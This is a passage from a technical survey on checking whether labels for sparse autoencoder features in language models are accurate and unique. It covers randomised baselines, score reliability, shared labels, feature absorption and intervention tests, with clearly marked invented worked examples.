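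In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the embedding with new random noise each time a token appeared, so the same token never produced the same input twice. Labels for that version scored close to chance, so the test can give low scores.

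One possible explanation is that a model with random weights still receives the same input whenever it reads "March", so an SAE can find a feature that fires only on that word. The label "the word March" would be true even though the model has learned nothing about months.

Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why random weights need not destroy such patterns. Suppose the input is a mixture of a few active concepts, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros and each column of $D$ is the direction of one concept. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

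$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W \times \text{noise}$$

The concepts now have different directions, but the same few are active, so an SAE may still find them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments, small random networks with such steps seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers left open which effect matters more in language models.

The trained and random models did differ in the kind of feature they produced. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens, using the same entropy formula that measures name agreement. A feature that fires only on "March" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on all 12 month names has 3.6 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random models mostly stayed specific to one or a few tokens. The noise control also had high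 entropy, so high entropy indicates abstraction only if the feature also has a label that scores well.

To test a date feature, a researcher could train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model, find the best date feature in that SAE, and score it and the original feature on the same texts. The most useful texts would contain strings whose meaning depends on context, such as "May", which can be a month or the first word of a question, and "3/14", which can be a date or a fraction. A feature that only recognises tokens will score well on ordinary dates but badly on these texts.

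Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is random and never changes, but the SAE still learns when the feature should fire.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights decide which inputs excite each feature, and the SAE learns only the threshold and the direction.
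- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.

On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored close to a fully trained SAE: 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding single features that track a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model. The interpretability scores come from one run, so the 0.03 gap between them could be partly noise.

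The baselines' features can still be meaningful. The underlying model is fully trained, and its activations group similar texts together, so texts that lie far along a random direction may share a topic, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for BERT. In the soft-frozen baseline, training can also move features toward useful directions. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

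Korznikov and colleagues found more direct evidence using artificial data, where they knew the true features. They built activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore didn't guarantee that an SAE had found the right features.

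These experiments bear on two conclusions, first that the label "dates" correctly describes when a feature fires, and second that the feature shows something the model learned about dates. If a randomised baseline does equally well, the second conclusion loses support but the first is unaffected. Someone can still use the feature to find dates in text, but explaining how the model represents dates requires evidence that the baseline can't reproduce. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that the average scores don't show it.

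### Whether the score would come out the same again

van der Ben and colleagues measured how far scores depend on choices that should not matter much. They used about 250 features in most tests, from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each feature, they varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the label, and scored the result again. Their main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

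$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within features}}}$$

The ICC is 0.5 when scores vary as much between different features as between repeated runs on the same feature. An ICC of 0 means that a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers call values above 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

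| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | FADE's purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, but its stability was poor when the random draw changed, and fuzzing was more stable in that case. Fuzzing was the only score that also changed a lot when the label was reworded without changing its meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote the new wordings and judged them, which could have made the other scores look too stable. But a smaller test with wordings by GPT-4o mini gave similar results for simulation and detection.

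Real differences between text collections can explain some of this disagreement, as with sermons and the invented feature. They are a less convincing explanation for the poor agreement that van der Ben and colleagues also found between the Pile and C4, two broad collections of general text.

Variation in scores between draws is harder to justify. Each draw took ten texts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most, and the explainer wrote a new label from them. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The test texts, not the labels, must have caused most of the variation in the simulation score.

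Part of the instability comes from the small size of the tests. Detection used only ten firing and ten silent texts per feature, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05. That is about the standard deviation of scores across features in these draws, so a single answer could move a feature from average to clearly above average. The low ICC is strong evidence against trusting one small test, but a larger test might be much more stable.

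In Pythia, the top-ten lists of features by detection score from two draws shared about one feature on average, and the lists by fuzzing score shared about two. But the average detection score over all features stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

Averages are not always stable, though. The mean simulation score in Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Random differences between about 240 features would move the mean by only about 0.02, so something in each draw must have affected most features at once, possibly the choice of comparison texts. This shift also lowers the ICC, but it can't fully explain the low ICC, because the ten best features overlapped across draws no more than expected by chance.

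These results make it risky to compare SAEs from different papers. For every score and both models, the four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design, which accounted for 15% at most.

### How many runs and how many texts

Averaging several runs makes a score more reliable. If one run has an intraclass correlation of $\text{ICC}$ and the errors in different runs are independent, the average of $k$ runs has a reliability of

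$$\frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

Based on the detection results above, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws for Pythia and 40 for Apertus. For fuzzing, it would take about 6 and 16 draws. No number of draws would be enough for simulation, because its ICC was not above 0. These figures apply to tests with 20 texts. One test with several hundred texts may work as well as many small ones, at least where the noise comes from the choice of texts.

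Reading more texts also narrows the interval around purity. In the worst case, 100 randomly chosen firing texts give a 95% interval of about ±0.10, and nearly 400 are needed for ±0.05. To measure sensitivity with the same precision, the researcher needs a similar number of texts that fit the label.

The invented collection is a sample of text, so its figures need intervals even if someone reads every relevant snippet. The purity of "dates" is 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.73, and its sensitivity is 0.60, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.67. Its IoU is a proportion, 120 out of 260, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.52. Converting those bounds with the formula that links IoU and F1 gives an interval of 0.57 to 0.69 for F1. For "dates or verse numbers", the F1 interval is 0.72 to 0.81, which supports the preference for that label.

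Those intervals assume that the snippets are independent and weighted equally. If several come from one document, or if the researcher has weighted them differently, a bootstrap is safer. The researcher draws documents at random with replacement until the new sample has as many documents as the original, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval. It accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the judge.

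The best way to find the source of the remaining variation is to change one thing at a time. Scoring the same label on new test texts shows how noisy the test is. Having the explainer write several labels from different examples, then scoring them all on the same texts, shows how much of the variation comes from the explainer. Giving the same label and texts to another judge shows how much comes from the judge. Van der Ben and colleagues combined the first two changes in their draws and used the same judge throughout, so their results don't show the effect of changing the judge.

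### What to report

van der Ben and colleagues propose that every paper should report the text collection, how the examples were sampled, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Their list leaves out the judge, which matters just as much, and it has no entry for baselines. A fuller record for the invented feature might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the invented feature (all figures invented) |
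|---|---|
| Label | Calendar dates that combine at least two of day, month and year, with a numeral |
| Feature | Model, layer, SAE, training seed and index number |
| Firing rule | Activation above zero on at least one token |
| Collection | 10,000 random snippets, with their source, length and language |
| Texts read | All 180 firing snippets and all 1,820 silent ones with a numeral |
| Purity | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.73) |
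| Sensitivity | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) |
| F1 | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69) |
| Baselines | 0.04 for the label "text"; 0.00 to 0.03 for 20 shuffled labels |
| Explainer | Name, version, prompt, and the examples it received |
| Judge | Name, version and prompt, or the number of people and their instructions |
| Repeats | Purity of 0.61 to 0.72 in five draws of 60 firing snippets, with the random seeds |

The SAE's training seed should be recorded because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features. Another team that trains its own SAE may find no feature that matches this one, even if it follows the rest of the procedure carefully. Publishing the SAE's weights and the judge's individual answers would let that team test the original feature and calculate any statistic it prefers.

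## Checking whether the label singles out the feature

Even a complete record of this kind doesn't show whether the label "dates" fits other features equally well. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation between concepts and features as many-to-many. One feature can represent several concepts, which is called polysemanticity, and several features can share one label. A researcher has to compare features with each other to find shared labels.

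### How often features share a label

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that people had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. (The counts for the two models add up to 747, and removing the one duplicate McCann mentions would leave 746, so the exact figures may be slightly off.)

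McCann also measured how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely features takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed. If $n_a$ features have label $a$, someone who reads that label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits. On average, the label therefore carries

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one of four equally likely features takes 2 bits of information. If two features are labeled "dates" and two are labeled "names", 1 bit remains after reading the label, so the label provides 1 bit. If three are labeled "dates" and one is labeled "names", an average of $\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 = 1.19$ bits remains, so the label provides only 0.81 bits.

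Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely features.

The measure compares exact wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" count as different labels. McCann expects automatically written labels to repeat more than these, but has not tested this. They might still score better simply because they are longer and rarely match word for word. Adding each feature's index number to its label would raise the result to the full 9.50 bits without improving any description.

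### Why the count is so high

The 722 features are not a random sample. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia 70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the teacher is" and "the teachers are", and how a classifier built on it tells professors' biographies from nurses'. They labelled the features involved. A study of agreement will turn up many features for plural nouns. The 15 most common labels in McCann's count all concern singular and plural, verb forms or pronouns, and cover 326 of the 722 features. Labels in a whole dictionary may repeat less often. But the count leaves out unlabelled features, some of which would share these labels.

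Many of the repeats are also in different parts of the model. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of about 5.6 features in each. Anyone who looks up a feature normally knows where it is. A model may well represent plural nouns at several layers, in which case the shared label is correct. Repeats in a single place are harder to justify. Ten features labelled "she" all come from one combination of layer and component, as do nine labelled "promotes plural verb forms".

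The annotators knew how some of these features differ, noting that one "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra and another in scientific text. If a feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, the label "plural nouns" is too broad for it, and properly measuring sensitivity would already show that. If two features fire on exactly the same texts, no description of when they fire can separate them. As McCann points out, two such features will also get the same detection score if they have the same label.

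### Discrimination scoring

For features that overlap without being identical, McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a reference collection and record which texts each feature fires on.
2. Find the features, say eight, whose firings overlap most with the target feature's. The overlap (Jaccard similarity) is the IoU of the two sets of firing texts.
3. For each of these neighbours, draw pairs of texts. Only the target fires on the first text of a pair, and only the neighbour fires on the second.
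4. Give a judge the target's label and ask how well it fits each text.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which the label fits the target's text better, and average over the neighbours.

A score of 0.5 should mean that the label does not distinguish between the features. But McCann's formula counts ties as failures, so with a yes-or-no judge, a label that fits both texts would score 0. Counting each tie as half a success would give that label the correct score of 0.5.

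Suppose that 100 of the 200 dates in the invented collection include a year, and that a second feature, also labelled "dates", fires on exactly those 100 snippets. The original feature fires on 70 of them, and also on 50 dates without a year, 45 verse numbers and 15 other numerals. The overlap is 70/210, or 0.33. Only the original feature fires on 110 snippets, and only the second fires on 30. A judge who applies every label correctly would produce these scores:

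| Feature | Label | Discrimination (invented) | F1 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dates | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Original | Dates or verse numbers | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Original | Dates without a year, or verse numbers | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Second | Dates | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Second | Dates that include a year | 1 | 1 |

"Dates" does badly for the original feature because it describes the second one better. Adding "that include a year" improves the second feature's label on both measures. But the label with the highest discrimination score for the original feature is a poor one, because it leaves out 70 dates with a year on which the feature also fires. Discrimination scoring uses only the texts on which two features differ, so a label can score well by leaving out what the features have in common. It should therefore supplement F1 rather than replace it.

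The result also depends on how the researcher chooses the neighbours. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare features by direction, by when they fire and by their effects on the model's output. They prove that two features can have the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions.

Zhang and Wang found a real case close to the first kind in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times, an overlap of 0.019. Their directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Choosing neighbours by overlap would miss this pair, even though both features could plausibly be labelled "determiners".

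McCann has not yet run discrimination scoring with a judge. Cost should not be an obstacle, because eight neighbours with four pairs of texts each come to 64 texts per feature, fewer than the 100 that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues assumed when they estimated the cost of detection. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has already used a related test, in which some of the texts that don't activate the feature do activate a similar one.

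McCann proposes dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which takes less work. The score for "plural nouns" might drop from 0.95 to 0.009. This penalises a correct general label as heavily as a vague one, and rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty. Publishing the unadjusted score alongside the number of features that share the label gives readers the same information without these problems.

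### When a label has to identify its feature

A true description is enough for someone who only wants to find dates in text. If the feature has good purity and sensitivity, it doesn't matter if another feature also responds to dates.

Shared labels also do no harm when the aim is to find every feature of a certain kind. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They examined the 67 features that mattered most to it and judged 55 irrelevant to profession (for example, features that promote words associated with women). They switched off all of these, so it made no difference how many could have shared a label. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from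 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

Singling out a feature matters when a claim is about that feature in particular, such as "the model uses the dates feature to answer this question" or "these two SAEs learned the same dates feature". An index number identifies the feature, but readers also need to know how that feature differs from others that fit the label.

### Feature splitting

Features can share a label because the SAE has split one concept among them, which researchers call feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature splitting into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) also reports SAEs splitting what seemed to be a single concept into many features.

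In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. They test for this kind of splitting by training a simple classifier on the one feature that best predicts the concept, then on the best two. If the second feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split.

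Each of these features has low sensitivity under the label "starts with L". A narrower label, such as "starts with a lower-case l", fixes this.

### Feature absorption

Narrowing the label helps much less with absorption, where a feature for birds might not fire on robins because robins have their own feature. Chanin and colleagues give the example of feature 6510 in another Gemma SAE. It seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to the word "short", fires instead. A reader of the label "starts with S" could not predict this exception.

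This happens because SAEs are trained to activate few features. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activations on the word "short" are the sum of the two. If the SAE has a separate feature for each direction, both must be active, with a total activation of 2. If the "short" feature points along the sum instead, it is the only one needed, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the second. It has no drawback on other words, because "short" always starts with S.

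Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. It therefore fired on 20% of inputs, with a purity of 1 and a sensitivity of 20/25, or 0.80.

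Reading a feature's top examples can't reveal absorption, because those examples don't include the inputs where the feature should have fired but didn't. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. Absorption may partly explain why Tian and colleagues measured lower sensitivity in wider SAEs.

### Finding the feature that took over

To detect absorption, a researcher starts with the texts that the label fits but the feature misses, and looks at which other features fire there. Chanin and colleagues first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept directly from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on a text where the feature is silent, the model has registered the concept and other features may be carrying it. The probe has a direction $\mathbf{p}$, and the SAE's reconstruction splits the activations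 along that direction into one contribution per feature:

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p} \approx \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{p} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p})$$

Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" probe as feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so the two features contribute about equally.

Chanin and colleagues then measure how much each feature affects the model's ability to name the first letter. They count a case as absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is clearly larger than the next feature's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. They consider this rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases where the effect is spread across several features or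 the main feature still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later token.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures absorption by how much features contribute to the activation along the probe's direction. It counts absorption as full when the main features are inactive and one other feature supplies at least 40% of that activation. It also measures partial absorption and extends the tests from first letters to families of concepts.

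In the invented example, the feature misses 80 of the 200 dates. Suppose 32 of those are in September, and a feature labelled "September" fires on all of them. That alone is weak evidence of absorption, because a September feature should fire on those dates anyway. The case is much stronger if the date feature fires on no September dates but on most others, and if the September feature's direction overlaps with that of a probe for dates. The label could then become "dates, except in September", which raises sensitivity from 0.60 to 120/168, or 0.71, but leaves the other 48 misses unexplained. Someone who needs to find all dates could instead use both features together, which would catch 152 of the 200 but also pick up phrases like "in September" that the rule doesn't count as dates.

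Some papers use "absorption" for nearly the opposite problem, in which one general feature replaces the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this saves an SAE effort. Suppose $k$ members of a family, such as kinds of fruit, are present at once, each differing from the shared "fruit" direction by an amount $\alpha$, and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$ in total, while a single shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is at least as cheap when

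$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2 for two fruits and 1.33 for four. Labelling the shared feature "apples" would give low purity, and a label like "starts with S" has low sensitivity. A published absorption rate is therefore ambiguous without its definition.

### Do SAEs learn hierarchies of concepts?

Absorption arises when one concept implies another, so several research groups have tried to make SAEs represent both levels. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested sets of features, and each set has to reconstruct the activations alone, so the general features can't leave some cases to the specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an artificial test in which this avoided the absorption that an ordinary SAE showed. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports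 that disrupting patterns of word co-occurrence in the training text reduced absorption in two language models.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues tested six SAE designs on image models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). In a good hierarchy, a general feature such as "tennis" should be active whenever a specific one such as "tennis racket" is, and usually at least as strongly. They could arrange about a third of an ordinary SAE's features into sensible families, but most of the hierarchies had only two levels, except in a Matryoshka variant with nested limits on the number of active features.

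The Matryoshka designs reduced absorption but left a softer form of it, in which the general feature still fires, but more weakly when the specific one is strong. These results come from images and may not hold for text. If they do, counting only strong activations as firing, which can raise a label's purity, may exclude the cases that a more specific feature also covers. Researchers can check for this by measuring sensitivity at both thresholds, separately for each subtype of the concept.

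## Testing whether the model uses the feature as labelled

The checks so far compare a label with the texts on which its feature fires. Testing the separate claim that the model uses the feature requires changing the feature's value and observing the output.

### Concepts a model represents but may not use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised studies that rank neurons by how well a separate classifier can read a property from them. Such rankings show where a model encodes the property, which may not be where the model uses it.

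For example, Llama-3.1-8B represents the 12 months as points around a circle, and a simple probe can recover the circle from the activations on a month's name. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle. When they copied part of the model's internal state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The model may still use the circle for something else.

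Whether the model uses the feature matters when someone wants to edit what the model knows, steer its output, or explain why it gave an answer. Someone who only wants to find dates in text or run a monitor doesn't need to know this.

Activations alone can't settle it, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Let $F(\mathbf{h})$ be the model's output, such as the log-probability of an answer, given activations $\mathbf{h}$. Suppose that natural prompts move $\mathbf{h}$ only along certain directions, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be perpendicular to all of them. Then

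$$G(\mathbf{h}) = F(\mathbf{h}) + \mathbf{u}\cdot(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}_0)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the activation on any natural prompt, equals $F$ on every natural prompt, because the extra term is zero there. An intervention that moves $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{u}$ would still affect $F$ and $G$ differently. No amount of data on natural activations and outputs can tell the two apart.

The researcher can use one backward pass per prompt to calculate how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in a feature. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, this calculation correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit of output to activation. In an example chosen to illustrate the gap, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9%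 of the time. Removing the feature that ranked first on activation evidence hardly changed that figure, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

### Swapping the feature's value

Huang and colleagues, whose tests of when neurons fire found many errors in GPT-4's labels, also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons as labelled. They illustrate the method with a neuron labelled as representing years:

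1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model solves perfectly, such as completing "The year after Y is".
2. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
3. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one.
4. Check the answer. If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in this task.

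Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the answer changes as expected. High accuracy on a single task is strong evidence for the label, while low accuracy is weaker evidence against it because the model might use the neuron in some other task.

Huang and colleagues chose concepts that cover about 80,000 of the GPT-4 labels, and ran two tasks for each. Their examples include these:

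| Concept | Task | Prompt and expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Unit conversion | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" → "3.2" |
| Numbers | Comparison | A sentence that dates a war to 1935 and a man's birth to 1937, ending "which was a few years" → "after" |
| Verbs, time expressions | Verb tense | "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" → "played" |
| Locations | Capital cities | "The capital of Canada is" → "Ottawa" |

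Huang and colleagues also swapped groups of neurons, from the 1% of a layer whose labels best fitted the concept up to the whole layer. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did far better than either, and in the first layer the top 20% of these, still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. In no task did swapping a single neuron change the model's behaviour as its label predicted.

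The result is about neurons, so SAE features could do better. The year example also has a limitation that matters more for SAE features. If a feature has an activation of about 8 on every year, replacing its activation on one year with its activation on another changes almost nothing. Such a feature indicates that a year is present but not which year, so a fair test has to depend on whether a year is present.

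### Features best described by their effect

Some features are much easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives the example of a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common.

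*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates input features from output features. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about primary things. A feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" worked much better for steering. At the right strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess.

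Arad and colleagues gave each feature an input score and an output score. Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers, features with high output scores were mostly in late ones, and few features scored high on both. However, a feature gets a high input score only if it fires on the same tokens that it promotes. A feature that fires on "March" and promotes "14" would score low, even though its input is easy to describe. The output score is more useful in practice, since keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the promoted words.

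Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried writing labels from the output side. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer receives the list of tokens and writes a label. They compared these labels with ordinary ones, written from top-activating texts, on two tests:

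- In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the label and five that don't. The label passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the first five.
- In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A judge sees the label and the three sets of texts and has to pick the right set. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

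Labels from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels from promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15–30%. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence, or joining the labels, usually beat any single method on both tests. For Gemma 2, the gain over the best single method was 6–10%.

Both tests are lenient. "Numerals" would probably pass the input test for the invented date feature, and might also pass the output test if neither random feature was related to numbers. The results are therefore better evidence for comparing methods than for judging whether a particular label is exact.

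Input and output labels can also complement each other. One feature fired on text about business and competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two labels for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and 13% had no clear relation. The labels for GPT-2 feature 475, "dates in January" and "promotes the endings of words that start with Jan", might also describe different aspects that make sense together, since both are informative.

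### Reading the effect from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe features without running any text. They compare the weights that make a feature fire with the model's token embeddings, which indicates what input tokens the feature detects. They also compare the weights through which it acts with the output matrix, which indicates what tokens it promotes. About a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". This share depends on the threshold for "coherent", so its changes across layers are more informative than its size. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features mostly detected tokens and late ones mostly promoted them.

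Liu and Deng then set 100 of the coherent features per layer to zero, each on the text where it was most active. In 88–100% of pairs, this changed the score of the promoted token more than removing a comparable feature without coherent tokens did. As they acknowledge, the check tests only a feature's effect on the output, because setting a feature to zero can't show what made it fire.

Other features had little effect on particular tokens but directed the next layer's attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between words. A date feature might work this way by linking a later word to the date it refers to. A list of promoted tokens or a sample of steered text probably wouldn't reveal that.

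### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues proposed a score that tests output labels without a forced choice between texts. A language model reads what the subject model wrote with the feature amplified, followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the score depends on how likely it thinks the label is as the next words:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{text with the feature amplified})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

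If the label "numbers" had a probability of 0.5% after ordinary text and 2% after amplified text, it would score $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The score uses 30 prompts per feature, each cut off at the first token where the feature fires and then continued for up to eight tokens.

Amplification has to be comparable between features, because any feature becomes easy to describe if it is amplified until the model repeats one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

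Intervention scores were higher for features of a trained SAE than for those of a randomly initialised one, higher for real labels than for shuffled ones, and higher in later layers. At the layer studied most closely, they had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have an effect that is easy to describe. FADE's faithfulness score, which also uses steered text, can also test whether the model uses a feature as labelled.

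### Testing many features at once

A researcher who tests thousands of features will find some effects by chance. If none of the 24,576 features in one of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries affected a task, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about 1,229 false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that intervention studies generally don't correct for this.

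*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes a correction. For each feature, the method compares the model's output on the same prompt with and without the feature, and updates a number called an e-value after each prompt. If the feature is not needed for the task, its expected e-value is at most 1, so the chance that the e-value reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds whenever the researcher decides to stop, unlike the error rate of an ordinary significance test.

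A further step limits the expected share of false discoveries to $\alpha$. The researcher ranks the $K$ e-values from highest to lowest and accepts the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

With 89 features and $\alpha = 0.05$, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,780, but six discoveries need only 297 each. Khera made six discoveries among 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Five of the six features had published interpretations that fitted the task. An earlier method based on activations made no discoveries on the same data.

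The correction limits false claims that a feature matters to the task, but a feature can matter even if its label is wrong. The sixth feature may be mislabelled, or its label may describe a part of the task that nobody expected.

### When nothing changes

Suppose a researcher sets the date feature to zero and the model's answers stay the same. Before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature, the researcher should rule out several other explanations.

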